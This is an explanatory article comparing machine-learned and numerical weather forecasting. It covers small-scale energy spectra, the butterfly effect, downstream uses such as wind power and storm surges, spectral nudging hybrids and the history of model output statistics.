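These findings seem to conflict with the spectra that Price and colleagues published, and one likely reason is the choice of variable. Humidity varies a great deal over short distances, so a little noise barely changes its spectrum. The upper-level wind has very little energy at small scales. With a slope of −3, it has a thousandth as much energy at wavenumber 100 as at wavenumber 10. The same relative amount of noise is therefore easier to detect in the wind spectrum, though it still has almost no effect on the CRPS.

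### Four ensembles, one starting date

In *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026) extended this kind of test to four learned or hybrid ensembles. They compared winds at 500 hPa in five-day forecasts from 26 June 2021, with 50 members per model. The table gives the noise and loss each model uses and its results at small scales. The last column compares the energy after 108 hours with the energy at the start.

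| Model | Random numbers | Loss | Amount of energy | Change in energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenCast | Independent at each point | Diffusion | Realistic | Rises |
| AIFS-ENS | Independent at each point of an internal grid | CRPS at each point | Realistic | Rises |
| FourCastNet 3 | Correlated in space and time | CRPS at each point and wavenumber | Realistic | Near zero, with a peak around wavenumber 100 |
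| NeuralGCM ensemble | Correlated in space and time | CRPS at each point and up to wavenumber 80 | Too low above about wavenumber 70 | Falls |

Energy at small scales fell in the IFS ensemble. All four models were close to the IFS up to about wavenumber 50, a wavelength of 800 km, so the differences are confined to smaller scales.

NeuralGCM's energy changed most like the IFS's, although it decreased less at the finest scales. Chen and colleagues think its equations of motion are the reason. But its forecasts had too little small-scale energy and too little disagreement between members. At wavenumber 100, its spread began at less than a tenth of the IFS ensemble's and did not grow as expected. In the first forecasts, the spread above this wavenumber looked like white noise. The team traces this to the random numbers added when the model converts the starting state into its internal form.

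Part of this comes from NeuralGCM's coarse grid. The ensemble version has a spacing of 1.4°, about 156 km, so a 400 km wave spans fewer than three grid intervals. Even a conventional numerical model would damp such waves heavily. The grid cannot represent waves above about wavenumber 130, so anything the analysis found beyond that must come from converting the forecasts to another grid.

The study has two other limits. It uses one starting date, which the team chose because thunderstorms were unusually active over North America, so the results may not hold in quieter weather. The team also converted all fields to a 1° grid, which removes waves shorter than about 220 km. Three of the four models and the IFS data had a 0.25° grid, and averaging them onto the coarser grid removes much of any speckle between neighbouring points, so the test may understate the noise.

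The two studies' results also differ at the largest scales. Chen and colleagues found that GenCast's spread grew at about the same rate as the IFS ensemble's, while Kim and colleagues found that GenCast's spread grew too slowly. The study that used a year of forecasts provides stronger evidence, though the two studies used different heights.

### Why does the IFS lose energy at small scales?

Both teams treat the loss of small-scale energy in the IFS as the correct behaviour, but they explain it differently. *Good Forecast, Missing Physics* attributes it to dissipation, the conversion of the wind's energy into heat. Chen and colleagues use the theory of two-dimensional turbulence to interpret it as a net transfer of energy from small eddies to large ones.

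The energy at wavenumber $k$ changes for several reasons at once:

$$\frac{\partial E(k)}{\partial t} = T(k) + S(k) - D(k)$$

$T(k)$ is the net energy arriving from other wavenumbers, $S(k)$ is the energy added by processes such as thunderstorms, and $D(k)$ is the energy lost to dissipation. $T$ is negative where more energy leaves than arrives, and it sums to zero over all wavenumbers. Chen and colleagues subtracted the starting spectrum from the later one, which gives only the combined effect of the three terms over time. Dissipation can remove energy at small scales while new weather systems add it at large ones, without any energy passing between the two. The test alone cannot show whether dissipation or transfer is responsible for the change.

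Distinguishing dissipation from a transfer of energy to larger scales requires calculating the transfer. Brune, in *The Spectral Kinetic Energy Budget in a Mechanistic GCM*, calculated all the terms of the energy budget in a global circulation model. In the upper troposphere, horizontal motion moved energy from the scale of highs and lows to the mesoscale. Li and colleagues, in a partial calculation, also found energy passing from larger to smaller scales at 400 km in ERA5. According to the atmospheric researcher Morfa Avalos, theory predicts a transfer to larger scales for the large-scale flow, but not for the mesoscale. Dissipation is therefore the better explanation for the loss below 400 km.

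The IFS ensemble may also be losing energy that came from the perturbations in each member's initial state. These perturbations represent errors in the analysis, and some of their fine detail may not fit the model's dynamics. The learned models in Chen and colleagues' test did not start from the same perturbed states, so their initial spectra are not an equivalent baseline.

Using the IFS's energy loss as the standard has a more basic problem. Dissipation constantly removes energy from the real atmosphere, but other processes replace it. Averaged over a year of starting dates, the real atmosphere's spectrum is almost the same five days later. A perfect model started from perfect data should therefore show almost no average change with lead time. FourCastNet 3's small net change, which Chen and colleagues count as a failure, could be closer to reality than the IFS's decline. To check this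 for a single date, the team would need to compare the forecasts with the atmosphere's spectrum five days later, since the thunderstorms could have weakened by then.

The true spectrum is itself uncertain. NOAA's *New research challenges long-held belief about kinetic energy spectrum in the troposphere* describes inconsistencies between reanalyses and models, and reports that small-scale energy in the GFS depends strongly on how the model represents tropical thunderstorms and damping. The researchers concluded that the real mesoscale spectrum is "basically unknown". The evidence of noise in GenCast doesn't depend on knowing the true spectrum, because a steady rise is no more realistic than a steady fall, and the grainy maps don't resemble those from ERA5 or the IFS.

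### Can better training remove the noise?

Chen and colleagues suggest that the excess energy in GenCast and AIFS-ENS comes from using independent random numbers at each point. FourCastNet 3 and NeuralGCM use correlated random numbers and don't have this excess. But they are also trained with a spectral loss, which GenCast and AIFS-ENS lack, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the noise from that of the loss.

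A new ensemble version of Bris, the Norwegian model with a 2.5 km grid over northern Europe, helps to separate them. Nordhagen and colleagues compared three versions of Bris. The first makes single forecasts and is trained to minimise squared error, the second is trained on the CRPS at each grid point, and the third adds a spectral CRPS over the Nordic region. Both CRPS versions take independent random numbers at each point of an internal grid, as AIFS-ENS does.

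In forecasts for June 2025, the squared-error version was too smooth. The version with only the pointwise CRPS had realistic energy at larger scales but too much at the smallest, especially below about 10 km, and its rain showers broke up into speckle. Adding the spectral CRPS removed most of this excess. Of the three versions, the one with both terms had the most realistic wind spectrum when compared with the numerical model MEPS, and its winds had lost only a little energy at the shortest wavelengths by 60 hours.

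The spectral term works because it scores each wave separately, so it penalises noise that is small at each grid point but large compared with the real weather at fine scales. A speckle of 0.5 m/s adds little to a typical wind error of several metres per second, but it can be the largest part of the forecast in the shortest waves, which have very little energy.

So independent random numbers don't always produce excess energy. It is less certain how much of the improvement came from the loss, because the two CRPS versions also differed in their training. Nordhagen and colleagues trained the spectral version on chains of steps out to 36 hours over the Nordic region, but used only single steps there for the other version. Training on chains can also change the amount of small-scale energy.

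The spectral version produced better patterns without losing accuracy. Over a year of forecasts for 254 Norwegian weather stations, its CRPS was on average 13% better than that of MEPS for temperature and 10% better for sea-level pressure, but less than 1% better for wind and rain. Its ensemble members still contained some fine noise and were too similar to one another. In Storm Dave, which hit southern Norway in April 2026, it placed the strong winds well but underestimated their peak.

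FourCastNet 3 is further evidence that the noise is avoidable. It came close to ERA5 on both spectral fidelity and balance in the comparison by Garg and colleagues.

### The butterfly effect

The tests so far measure how much small-scale energy a forecast has. A separate test is whether small disturbances grow as they do in a numerical model. In 1969, the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that small-scale errors grow and spread to larger scales so quickly that no improvement in observations could extend detailed forecasts beyond about two weeks. Researchers call this the butterfly effect.

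In numerical simulations, tiny differences between two nearly identical forecasts grow in three stages. They first grow in thunderstorms, and within 6 to 12 hours the clouds in the two forecasts no longer match. Gravity waves and air flowing out of the storms then spread the differences. Finally, the differences grow within the large-scale flow until the highs and lows no longer match either. Today's forecasts begin with errors so large that their growth starts at the final stage.

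A pilot study by Selz and Craig (2023) found that Pangu-Weather completely missed the fast early growth of very small errors, but behaved reasonably when the starting errors were as large as those in real forecasts. Selz and Craig repeated the test on six models in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2026). They ran five forecasts with each model from almost identical starting states, which differed by one thousandth of ECMWF's estimate of the error in its analysis. For comparison, they ran the German numerical model ICON on grids from 2.5 to 80 km.

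They looked for six signs of the butterfly effect. The results depended partly on whether a model ran on a graphics processor (GPU) or an ordinary processor (CPU).

| Sign | ICON | Pangu-Weather and Aurora; FourCastNet and NeuralGCM on CPUs | GraphCast and GenCast; FourCastNet and NeuralGCM on GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very fast early growth | Yes | No | To varying degrees |
| Growth begins where it rains | Yes | No | No |
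| Differences form another pattern than in ordinary ensembles | Yes | No | Varies |
| Growth begins at small scales | Yes | No | Partly |
| Divergent wind drives the growth | Yes | No | No |
| Forecasts have a limit that better data cannot extend | Yes | No | To varying degrees |

In ICON on the 2.5 km grid, the variance between forecasts grew about 100,000-fold in 12 hours. In the models in the middle column, it grew only at the slow rate typical of large errors, or decreased slightly at first. For them, each tenfold reduction in the starting differences extended the forecast by about the same number of days, without limit. ICON's limit was 12 to 13 days by the study's measure, in which a forecast lasts until the variance reaches a quarter of its final level.

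The models in the last column seem more realistic, but their early growth came from rounding errors and other numerical noise on the processors. On CPUs, this growth disappeared in FourCastNet and NeuralGCM, and GraphCast's differences shrank by a factor of about five. The team could run GenCast only on GPUs. The noise was spread evenly across the map instead of following the rain, so these models showed a limit to predictability for the wrong reason.

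GenCast was much sharper than the other learned models but still didn't show the main features of the butterfly effect. Smoothing does not explain this failure, because ICON on an 80 km grid showed those features even though it was about as smooth as most of the learned models. Selz and Craig blame the training data. ERA5 and ECMWF's analyses contain errors about a thousand times larger than the initial differences in the test. A network trained on them has no examples of how such tiny differences grow, and it gets the lowest loss by giving nearly the same forecast for nearly the same starting state. The problem also affects NeuralGCM, because its developers trained the learned part to match the same data.

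The test is limited evidence about generative ensembles. It used a single date, the same one that Chen and colleagues later chose. The team also gave every GenCast forecast the same random numbers, because different ones would have produced spread much larger than the tiny differences under study. The test therefore measured GenCast's response to a change in its starting state, not the behaviour of the ensemble that forecasters use.

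Generative models can learn this kind of growth from suitable data. In *Generative AI for efficient statistical computation of fluids*, a diffusion model of turbulent flow closely matched the spread that develops from a nearly exact starting state, while networks that make single forecasts produced almost no spread. But that work used simulated fluids, for which researchers can generate many outcomes from almost the same start. Selz and Craig suggest training a weather model on similar simulations, though they expect such a model to have little use in practical forecasting.

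### Does a weather forecast need realistic turbulence?

Learned ensembles can have these faults and still be the best forecasts available. Chen and colleagues themselves ask how much physical consistency to expect from models built for forecasting rather than general fluid simulation. For someone who needs the chance of frost in a particular town, the direct test is whether frost occurs as often as the forecast probabilities imply, and wind noise at 300 hPa has little bearing on that.

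The faults are also mostly at scales where little is predictable after the first day or two. No model can predict where a 300 km wave will be five days ahead, so replacing the noise with a realistic pattern in the wrong place would not make the forecast more accurate. This defence is weaker at short lead times, because GenCast's spectrum is already too flat after 12 hours, when some small-scale detail is still predictable and the noise can hide it. Calculating gradients from the forecast, for example to find the edge of the jet stream, also amplifies the noise.

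Selz and Craig see no sign that missing the butterfly effect harms current forecasts. Errors in the starting conditions would have to fall to about a tenth of their present size before the effect dominated. They acknowledge that it could matter sooner in rare situations, such as widespread thunderstorms over North America or a tropical cyclone turning into a midlatitude storm.

Whether a learned model reproduces the fast growth of small errors matters far more when researchers use it to study the atmosphere itself. *Testing the Limit of Atmospheric Predictability with a Machine Learning Weather Model* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) concludes that skilful single forecasts are possible far beyond two weeks, given accurate enough starting data. If the model used in that study lacks this fast error growth, it could give the same result even if the real atmosphere is less predictable. Selz and Craig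 consider numerical models more reliable for studying predictability, even where learned models forecast the weather equally well.

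## What happens when other systems use these forecasts as input?

Many weather forecasts go into another model before anyone acts on them. Power companies use forecast wind to predict electricity output, flood services use forecast rain to predict river levels, and forecasting centres combine each forecast with new observations to start the next one. A fault that barely affects a weather score can grow or disappear in the second model, depending on how that model responds to its input.

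### Wind power

The power in the wind is proportional to the cube of its speed. Suppose the wind is equally likely to be 8 or 12 m/s. A forecast of the average, 10 m/s, has a cube of 1,000, but the average of the two cubes, 512 and 1,728, is 1,120. The forecast therefore underestimates the expected power by about 11%. For any symmetrical distribution with mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$,

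$$\mathbb{E}[V^3] = m^3 + 3m\sigma^2$$

so the shortfall grows with the uncertainty.

Turbine limits can reverse the error, so that the average wind speed overstates output. A typical turbine reaches full output at about 12 m/s and shuts down at about 25 m/s to prevent damage. If the wind is equally likely to be 10 or 16 m/s, the average of 13 m/s implies full output, but the expected output is only 79% of that. If the wind is equally likely to be 20 or 28 m/s, the average of 24 m/s also implies full output, but the turbine will be shut down half the time.

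An ensemble avoids these errors if the user calculates the power for each member before averaging. A company can also fit its conversion formula to past forecasts and the output that followed. The fitted formula would associate a forecast of 10 m/s with an average cubed wind speed of 1,120, but it would still give the same estimate for the 8 m/s days and the 12 m/s days.

A learned ensemble can have weak winds for other reasons, such as a coarse grid. *Hybrid ensemble forecasting combining physics-based and machine-learning predictions through spectral nudging* (Polichtchouk, Lang and colleagues, 2026) compares five-day forecasts with weather station measurements in the Northern Hemisphere. Both the IFS ensemble and ECMWF's learned ensemble, AIFS-ENS, forecast strong winds too rarely. The shortfall was larger in AIFS-ENS, especially above 15–20 m/s. This would probably cause errors in power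 forecasts, but the study did not calculate power, and its wind measurements were taken 10 m above the ground, well below turbine height.

### Rivers, polluted air and storm surges

The same reasoning suggests what to expect in other uses. The following examples are calculations, not measured results.

River flow doesn't rise in proportion to rainfall because soil absorbs the first part of the rain. Suppose the soil in a river basin can absorb 30 mm, and a storm is equally likely to bring 60 mm or miss the basin. The average forecast is 30 mm, which would produce no runoff, but there is a 50% chance of 30 mm of runoff. A river model driven by the average forecast would miss the flood if the storm hit, even though the rainfall forecast has no bias.

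For pollutants, the direction of the wind matters as much as its speed. If a 10 m/s wind is equally likely to blow towards the north-east or the south-east, the average wind blows east at 7 m/s and carries a smoke plume over places that neither wind would reach. Weak vertical motion is also a problem, because it leaves pollutants at a lower height, where the wind may be quite different. Air rising at 7 cm/s climbs about 3 km in 12 hours, but with the 40% reduction that Bonavita found in Pangu-Weather's vertical velocities, it would climb only 1.8 km.

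A storm surge is a rise in sea level that occurs when strong winds push water towards the coast and low pressure in the storm lets the sea rise (Tahvildari, 2025, *How AI can improve storm surge forecasts to help save lives*). The sea rises about 1 cm for each hPa that the pressure drops. In Pangu-Weather's forecast of Typhoon Doksuri, the central pressure was 42 hPa too high, which would reduce the predicted rise beneath the storm's centre by about 42 cm. The IFS's error would reduce it by about 13 cm.

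The force of wind on the sea grows roughly with the square of the wind's speed. In Storm Ciarán, the learned models' strongest winds were about 15% below ERA5's, which implies a force about 28% weaker. The effect on the surge at a particular harbour would also depend on the storm's size and path and the shape of the coast. If the forecast storm is too wide, its extra width could make up for some of the missing wind.

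### Waves

Waves get their energy from the wind, so *SWADDL* (2026) describes wave forecasting as, to a first approximation, a problem of forcing. Light and moderate winds raise short waves that die down soon after the wind does. Large storms also create swell, which can cross an ocean. If a weather forecast makes a storm too weak, the predicted waves could therefore be too low on a distant coast days later.

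*Representing the Surface Ocean in ECMWF's data-driven forecasting system AIFS* (2026) describes a network that forecasts the atmosphere and the waves together. The network underestimated extremes in the atmosphere, but contrary to expectation, this did not directly make its highest waves too low. According to the paper, maps of wave height contain less fine detail than maps of surface wind. A wave's height depends on the wind along its whole path, so a gust missing at one point matters less.

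However, this joint network also trained on wave data, so it could learn to predict the right wave height even where its winds are too weak. A separate wave model can't correct for weak winds unless someone adjusts it to the learned forecasts.

ECMWF has also built a prototype in which AIFS forecasts drive a separate learned wave model. That model learned how waves respond to wind from a 1979–2023 record made by running ECMWF's numerical wave model with ERA5 winds. If AIFS winds are weaker than ERA5 winds, nothing in the learned wave model's training would correct for the difference. Published tests in which a learned forecast drives a physics-based wave or surge model are hard to find, so the size of the effect on those models remains uncertain.

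### Regional models

A regional model covers part of the world on a fine grid and takes the weather at its edges from a global forecast. It can add detail that the global forecast lacks, but only while the air is inside its area. A 20 m/s wind crosses 1,000 km in about 14 hours, so detail that takes a day to form would leave an area that wide before it had fully formed. If the winds and pressures at the edges are out of balance with each other, the regional model should also produce false gravity waves as its equations restore the balance. Both effects follow from how regional models work, but how large they are with learned forecasts at the edges would need to be tested.

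A more basic difficulty is that the forecasts may lack variables the other system needs. *ML-Physical Fusion Models Are Accelerating the Paradigm Shift in Operational Typhoon Forecasting* (2025) combines a typhoon model from Shanghai with forecasts from FuXi. FuXi does not forecast sea surface temperature, so the team took it from ECMWF. According to the paper, such a model typically makes typhoons much too weak without sea surface temperature.

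### Correcting a forecast with observations

Data assimilation depends on how a model responds to a correction, because instruments measure only some variables in some places. Satellites, for example, provide far more information about temperature than about wind, so the assimilation system has to work out what a temperature measurement implies about the wind.

In one common approach, it learns this from an ensemble. Let $a$ be the forecast temperature at some place, $y$ the measured temperature, $r$ the error variance of the measurement, and $b$ the forecast wind. The correction to the wind is

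$$\Delta b = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(a,b)}{\mathrm{var}(a)+r}\,(y-a)$$

where the variance and covariance come from the ensemble members. Suppose $\mathrm{var}(a)$ and $r$ are both 1 K², and the covariance is 2 K·m/s. A measurement 1 K warmer than the forecast then raises the wind by 1 m/s. If the members had the relation backwards, the same measurement would lower it by 1 m/s, and a correct observation would make the wind forecast worse.

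The other main approach to assimilation searches for the starting state that best fits all the observations over a period of a few hours. It uses estimates of how a small change in the starting state would alter the forecast later in that period. A learned model could forecast well from ordinary starting states and still respond wrongly to such a change. The learned models in Selz and Craig's tests missed the fast growth of tiny disturbances, but this is only weak evidence that they would respond wrongly in assimilation, where the corrections are much larger than those disturbances.

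#### Four learned models, one experiment

*An AI-Based OSSE Framework to Evaluate Learned Physical Consistency* (Diggikar, Halem and Raman, 2026) tests how a correction to one variable spreads to others in FourCastNet v2, GraphCast, Aurora and Prithvi WxC, a general-purpose weather network from NASA and IBM. An OSSE, or observing system simulation experiment, estimates how much a proposed instrument, such as a new satellite, would improve forecasts.

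The team ran each model for 60 days from 1 February 2023. The forecasts ran freely for the first 30 days, long enough to lose all resemblance to the actual weather. Every six hours after that, the team replaced one variable, such as temperature, with its value from a reanalysis and let the model adjust the others. The score for each pair of variables is the percentage by which replacing the first reduced the error in the second, compared with a free run. A negative score means that correcting one variable made the other less accurate.

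| Model | Average over all pairs | Temperature to eastward wind, 500 hPa, 2°N | Temperature to geopotential, 500 hPa, four latitudes | Wind to temperature, all levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prithvi WxC | 52.2% | 31% | 41 to 68% | 71.3% |
| Aurora | 46.2% | 52% | 66 to 82% | 68.9% |
| FourCastNet v2 | 42.6% | 6% | 19 to 40% | 55.4% |
| GraphCast | 20.5% | −8.5% | −162 to +5% | 27.7% |

The step from temperature to geopotential should be the easiest, because hydrostatic balance links the two directly. But GraphCast did worse with correct temperatures than without them at three of the four latitudes. It responded well to corrected winds at 40° and 60°N but did worse with them near the equator.

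GraphCast's results for corrected temperature come from a test that left out the top 11 of the model's 37 levels. When the team replaced temperature at all 37, the forecast broke down, with winds of almost 1,900 m/s near the South Pole by day 60. Leaving out the top levels prevented the breakdown, but its cause is unknown.

More correct information did not always help, either. Correcting both temperature and wind improved GraphCast's 500 hPa geopotential by 28 percentage points less than correcting only whichever helped more, and Aurora's by 7 points less. For FourCastNet v2 and Prithvi WxC, correcting both improved it by 12 and 5 points more. When the team corrected temperature only over land, errors over the sea fell by 2 to 62% within 100 km of the corrected area, but farther away three of the four models did worse than in their free runs. Real observations are also patchy, so this could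 matter in practice.

Diggikar and colleagues regard a positive response as evidence that a model has learned physical relations, but a network could also infer wind from temperature by statistical association. Their results near the equator make it hard to tell which explanation is right. In a 1969 experiment with a numerical model, temperature errors had to be below about 0.25°C before tropical winds improved appreciably. Prithvi WxC's wind at 2°N improved by 31% without added temperature errors, and still improved by 27% when the team added errors of about 0.7°C at 500 hPa. The network may have averaged out the added errors, which were correlated over only about 250 km, or it may have inferred the tropical wind from weather patterns elsewhere.

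The experiment also differs from real assimilation. By day 30 the forecasts were entirely wrong, so the corrections were huge, whereas an assimilation system corrects a forecast only a few hours old. The team replaced whole fields at once and did not weigh observations against the forecast. Each result comes from a single start date, and GraphCast's percentages are distorted because its free run was already deteriorating quickly by day 40. The test included no numerical model, so it is unclear what a good score would be. The large differences between models are still informative, because all four forecast well by the usual scores.

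### Nudging a numerical model towards a learned forecast

A hybrid system can avoid many of these problems by using only the reliable part of a learned forecast. In spectral nudging, a numerical model runs as usual, but at every step the program gently pulls the model's large-scale weather patterns towards those in a learned forecast. The model's equations produce all the smaller-scale patterns.

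Husain and colleagues at Environment and Climate Change Canada proposed this in 2024, nudging the Canadian global model towards GraphCast at wavelengths above about 2,250 km. Their forecasts stayed useful for up to 34 hours longer, according to Polichtchouk, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid weather prediction using spectral nudging toward machine-learning forecasts*, who tested a similar method at ECMWF. At full strength, their nudging adds one term to the equations of the IFS:

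$$\frac{\partial X}{\partial t} = \dots - \frac{X_{\text{IFS}}-X_{\text{AIFS}}}{\tau}$$

The dots stand for the model's usual physics, $X$ is either temperature (with a correction for moisture) or vorticity, and $\tau$ is 12 hours. If this term acted alone, the gap between the two forecasts would shrink to 37% of its original size after 12 hours and 14% after a day. The team applied the term only at wavenumbers up to 20, or wavelengths above about 2,000 km, and only below the stratosphere, where AIFS is less reliable.

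#### What the hybrids gained

The ECMWF team compared the hybrid with the ordinary IFS in more than 600 ten-day forecasts between June 2024 and February 2026. The hybrid gained 12 to 18 hours of skill outside the tropics and up to a day and a half in the tropics. The number of very bad six-day forecasts, those with an anomaly correlation below 0.4, fell from 6 to 3 over Europe, from 14 to 9 over North America and from 12 to 5 over East Asia.

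The hybrid kept the small-scale energy of the IFS. Its tropical cyclones were about as strong as the IFS's, and their track errors fell by up to 50 km. Errors in extreme heat and cold fell by up to 9%. Forecasts of heavy rain improved by up to 5% over hills and mountains in summer and became slightly, but not significantly, worse in winter. AIFS on its own still had about one more day of skill in the tropics and better forecasts of temperature near the ground.

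The ensemble version nudges each IFS member towards its own AIFS-ENS member. Polichtchouk and colleagues tested it in 207 forecasts with 50 members each, and it gained about half a day of forecast skill outside the tropics and up to two days within them. Cyclone winds were 10 to 15 knots too weak in both the hybrid and the ordinary IFS ensemble, compared with 23 to 30 knots in AIFS-ENS. In the tropics, however, the hybrid's forecasts of near-surface humidity were about 2% worse for the first six days.

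Regional typhoon models can use the same method. *Improving Typhoon Predictions by Integrating Data-Driven Machine Learning Models with Physics Models* (2024) nudges WRF, an American regional model, towards Pangu-Weather. The nudging excludes roughly the lowest 2 km of the atmosphere to avoid disturbing the storm near the surface. Polichtchouk and colleagues report that studies with other models have generally found better tracks and little change in intensity, and they found the same with the IFS.

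#### Faults that got through

The ECMWF experiments also measured cases where a learned forecast harmed the model that used it. When the team nudged divergence as well, errors appeared in tropical pressure. The Sun's heating makes the atmosphere pulse twice a day, and AIFS gives a forecast only every six hours, so it samples each pulse at two points. The nudging distorted the pulse, so the team left divergence out.

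Smoothing could also affect the large scales. A version of AIFS trained on chains of forecast steps out to 72 hours, as the operational one was, lost too much energy even at wavenumbers below 21. The team therefore trained a version on chains of only 36 hours. This version also forecasts on all 137 levels of the IFS, because interpolating from the 13 levels of the operational AIFS had reduced the gains in the first three days and made forecasts worse in some tropical regions with low cloud.

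#### How far down the scales can nudging go?

Environment and Climate Change Canada (2026) declared Canada's hybrid operational in May. The hybrid uses a learned model based on GraphCast. The department expected its six-day forecast to become as accurate as its five-day forecast, according to CHAT News Today's *Environment Canada to use AI in new weather forecasting model* (2026).

*Advancing Global Weather Prediction at ECCC Using Spectral-Nudging-Based Hybrid NWP-MLWP Modelling* (Separovic, Husain and colleagues, 2026) reports that nudging helps mostly at longer lead times, with negligible gains in the first 72 hours and fairly small ones near the ground. Improving the first three days would require nudging smaller scales too. Models trained on squared or absolute error are unsuitable for this because they forecast a smooth mean or median, and nudging towards it would smooth the numerical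 model's forecast as well.

Learned ensembles with realistic small-scale energy should not have this problem, but the first test at ECMWF showed little gain from them. In experiments with a coarser version of the IFS, Polichtchouk and colleagues raised the limit from wavenumber 21 to 42, which improved most upper-air scores by only another 1 to 2%, and raising it to 85 brought no further improvement. The learned ensemble in these experiments had a grid of about 120 km, so one with a finer grid might do better.

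## Did weather forecasting already have skill without physics in model output statistics?

Since 1968, American forecasters have used regression to correct the output of numerical models, a method known as model output statistics (MOS). The regression equations contain no laws of motion, but their forecasts for weather stations are more accurate than those of the numerical models alone. MOS forecasts also share several faults with learned weather models.

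### Regression on past forecasts

In the late 1960s, the main American numerical model had grid points 381 km apart and a lowest layer about 500 m deep. It could forecast large weather systems but not the afternoon temperature at a particular airport. Bob Glahn and Dale Lowry of the US National Weather Service used regression to fill this gap, and defined the method in a 1972 paper. Dallavalle (2020), in *Post-Processing Weather Prediction Model Output in the United States National Weather Service*, describes how it works. Developers collect the model's past forecasts and the weather that stations then observed, and fit an equation of the form

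$$\hat{y} = a_0 + a_1x_1 + a_2x_2 + \dots + a_kx_k$$

$\hat{y}$ is the forecast for a station, and the predictors $x_1,\dots,x_k$ are mostly values from the numerical forecast, interpolated to that station. The coefficients minimise the mean squared error over the past cases. A program adds predictors one at a time, choosing whichever reduces the error most. To make a new forecast, it puts values from the latest numerical forecast into the equation.

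The first MOS product, in June 1968, forecast wind at 105 places in the eastern United States (Glahn 2020, *Operational NWP Postprocessing*). It calculated each wind component from a constant and two outputs of a small numerical model. By December 2003, the temperature equations covered more than 1,500 stations and lead times up to eight days, and most equations had close to ten predictors (Carroll 2005, *GFS-Based MOS Temperature and Dewpoint Guidance for the United States*).

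### Perfect prog

An older method, which the meteorologist William Klein championed, fits the regression to observations alone. It relates the weather at the ground to the observed pressure pattern higher up at about the same time. Forecasters then apply the equation to a forecast map as if the map were perfect, so the method is called "perfect prog", short for perfect prognosis.

Glahn describes Klein's 1948 test of a method for forecasting five-day rainfall in the Tennessee Valley. The method chose the right rainfall class about two-thirds of the time when given observed maps, and did better than an official forecaster. When given maps that forecasters had drawn in advance, it was right only about a quarter of the time and did worse than the official forecasts.

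A perfect prog equation describes a relation in the atmosphere, so it works with any numerical model and at any lead time. A MOS equation also includes the errors of one model, so developers must refit it when that model changes, as NOAA's *What is MOS?* explains. When an error made the American model too dry from October 1969 to September 1970, the developers had to discard that year's data. AIFS has a similar weakness, since ECMWF had to fine-tune it in 2026 after revising the analysis it starts from.

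MOS was less general than Klein's method but turned out to be more accurate. In the first tests, the two were about equally good at forecasting maximum temperature. MOS did better in later experiments, in which Klein took part, and the National Weather Service switched its temperature forecasts to MOS in August 1973.

### An example with one predictor

Suppose a station's maximum temperature in winter averages 5°C, with a standard deviation of 4°C. The numerical model's forecasts vary by the same amount but average 7°C, so they are 2°C too warm. With the model's temperature $x$ as the only predictor, least squares gives

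$$\hat{y} = 5 + r\,(x-7)$$

where $r$ is the correlation between past forecasts and observations at that lead time. The table uses made-up correlations to show what happens as $r$ falls.

| Lead time | $r$ | MOS forecast if the model gives 15°C | Standard deviation of MOS forecasts | RMSE of the raw model | RMSE after removing only the bias | RMSE of MOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 0.95 | 12.6°C | 3.8°C | 2.4°C | 1.3°C | 1.2°C |
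| Day 4 | 0.8 | 11.4°C | 3.2°C | 3.2°C | 2.5°C | 2.4°C |
| Day 7 | 0.5 | 9.0°C | 2.0°C | 4.5°C | 4.0°C | 3.5°C |
| Day 10 | 0.2 | 6.6°C | 0.8°C | 5.4°C | 5.1°C | 3.9°C |

On day 1, almost all the improvement comes from removing the bias. By day 10, most of it comes from pulling the forecast towards the seasonal average. Always forecasting 5°C would have an RMSE of 4.0°C, and on day 10 the raw model does worse than that while MOS does slightly better. MOS and learned models both approximate the conditional mean, which causes the pull in MOS and the smoothing in learned models.

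Carroll reports the same drift towards normal temperatures in the real system. From about day four, the program more often chose predictors that represent the time of year, because the numerical forecast had become less useful.

### How much MOS improved forecasts

In *Model Output Statistics (MOS) Guidance for Short-Range Projections*, Dallavalle, Erickson and Maloney compared MOS with raw output from the GFS, the main American global model, at 300 stations in the winter of 2002–03. MOS had significantly lower errors for temperature and dew point, and more skill for wind speed at every lead time. MOS forecasts based on an older model, the NGM, also beat the raw GFS on station wind speed out to 51 hours, so correcting the older model helped more than switching to the newer one.

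Part of this advantage comes from regression estimating the usual difference between a grid value, which represents a wide area, and a station's reading, which may come from a valley or a coast.

At long lead times, the seasonal average is the useful baseline. Carroll found that, over 330 stations in 2003–04, MOS forecasts of maximum temperature on day eight still had smaller errors than the seasonal average, by about 0.5°F (0.3°C) in the warm season and almost 1°F in the cool season.

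### Too few extremes

In the example, the station's maximum temperature falls below −5°C on about one winter day in 160. For MOS to forecast −5°C a week ahead, the numerical model would have to predict −13°C, five standard deviations below the model's average. MOS would therefore almost never forecast such a cold day that far ahead.

Carroll warns forecasters that MOS has difficulty with very unusual conditions, because regression gives the mean outcome for a given set of predictor values. Over deep snow, for instance, its temperature forecasts can be much too high.

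Forecast winds were too weak for a similar reason. The developers forecast the eastward and northward components separately to get the wind's direction. Glahn found in 1970 that the speed calculated from these two forecasts was too low on average. GraphCast has the same bias, and the fact that such simple equations also produced it supports the explanation that averaging causes it.

The developers therefore fitted a separate equation for speed, but strong winds were still too rare in the forecasts. In December 1973 they began using whichever of the two speeds was higher, which helped only partly. In May 1975 they introduced "inflation", which in its usual form stretches each forecast's departure from the average $\bar{y}$:

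$$\hat{y}_{\text{inflated}} = \bar{y} + \frac{\hat{y}-\bar{y}}{r}$$

Inflation gives the forecasts as much variance as the observations. Dallavalle reports that it produced more forecasts of strong wind with only minor changes in RMSE. In theory, inflation raises the RMSE by about 5% at a correlation of 0.8 and by more at lower correlations. This is the same trade-off as in the retrained GraphCast. Inflation adds no information, so it cannot produce a storm that the numerical model missed.

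### Equations that contradict each other

Each MOS forecast comes from its own equation, so two forecasts for the same station can be incompatible. Carroll gives the example of a forecast daytime temperature of 87°F on a day with a forecast maximum of 85°F. The forecast dew point could also exceed the forecast temperature, which is physically impossible because the dew point is the temperature to which air must cool to become saturated.

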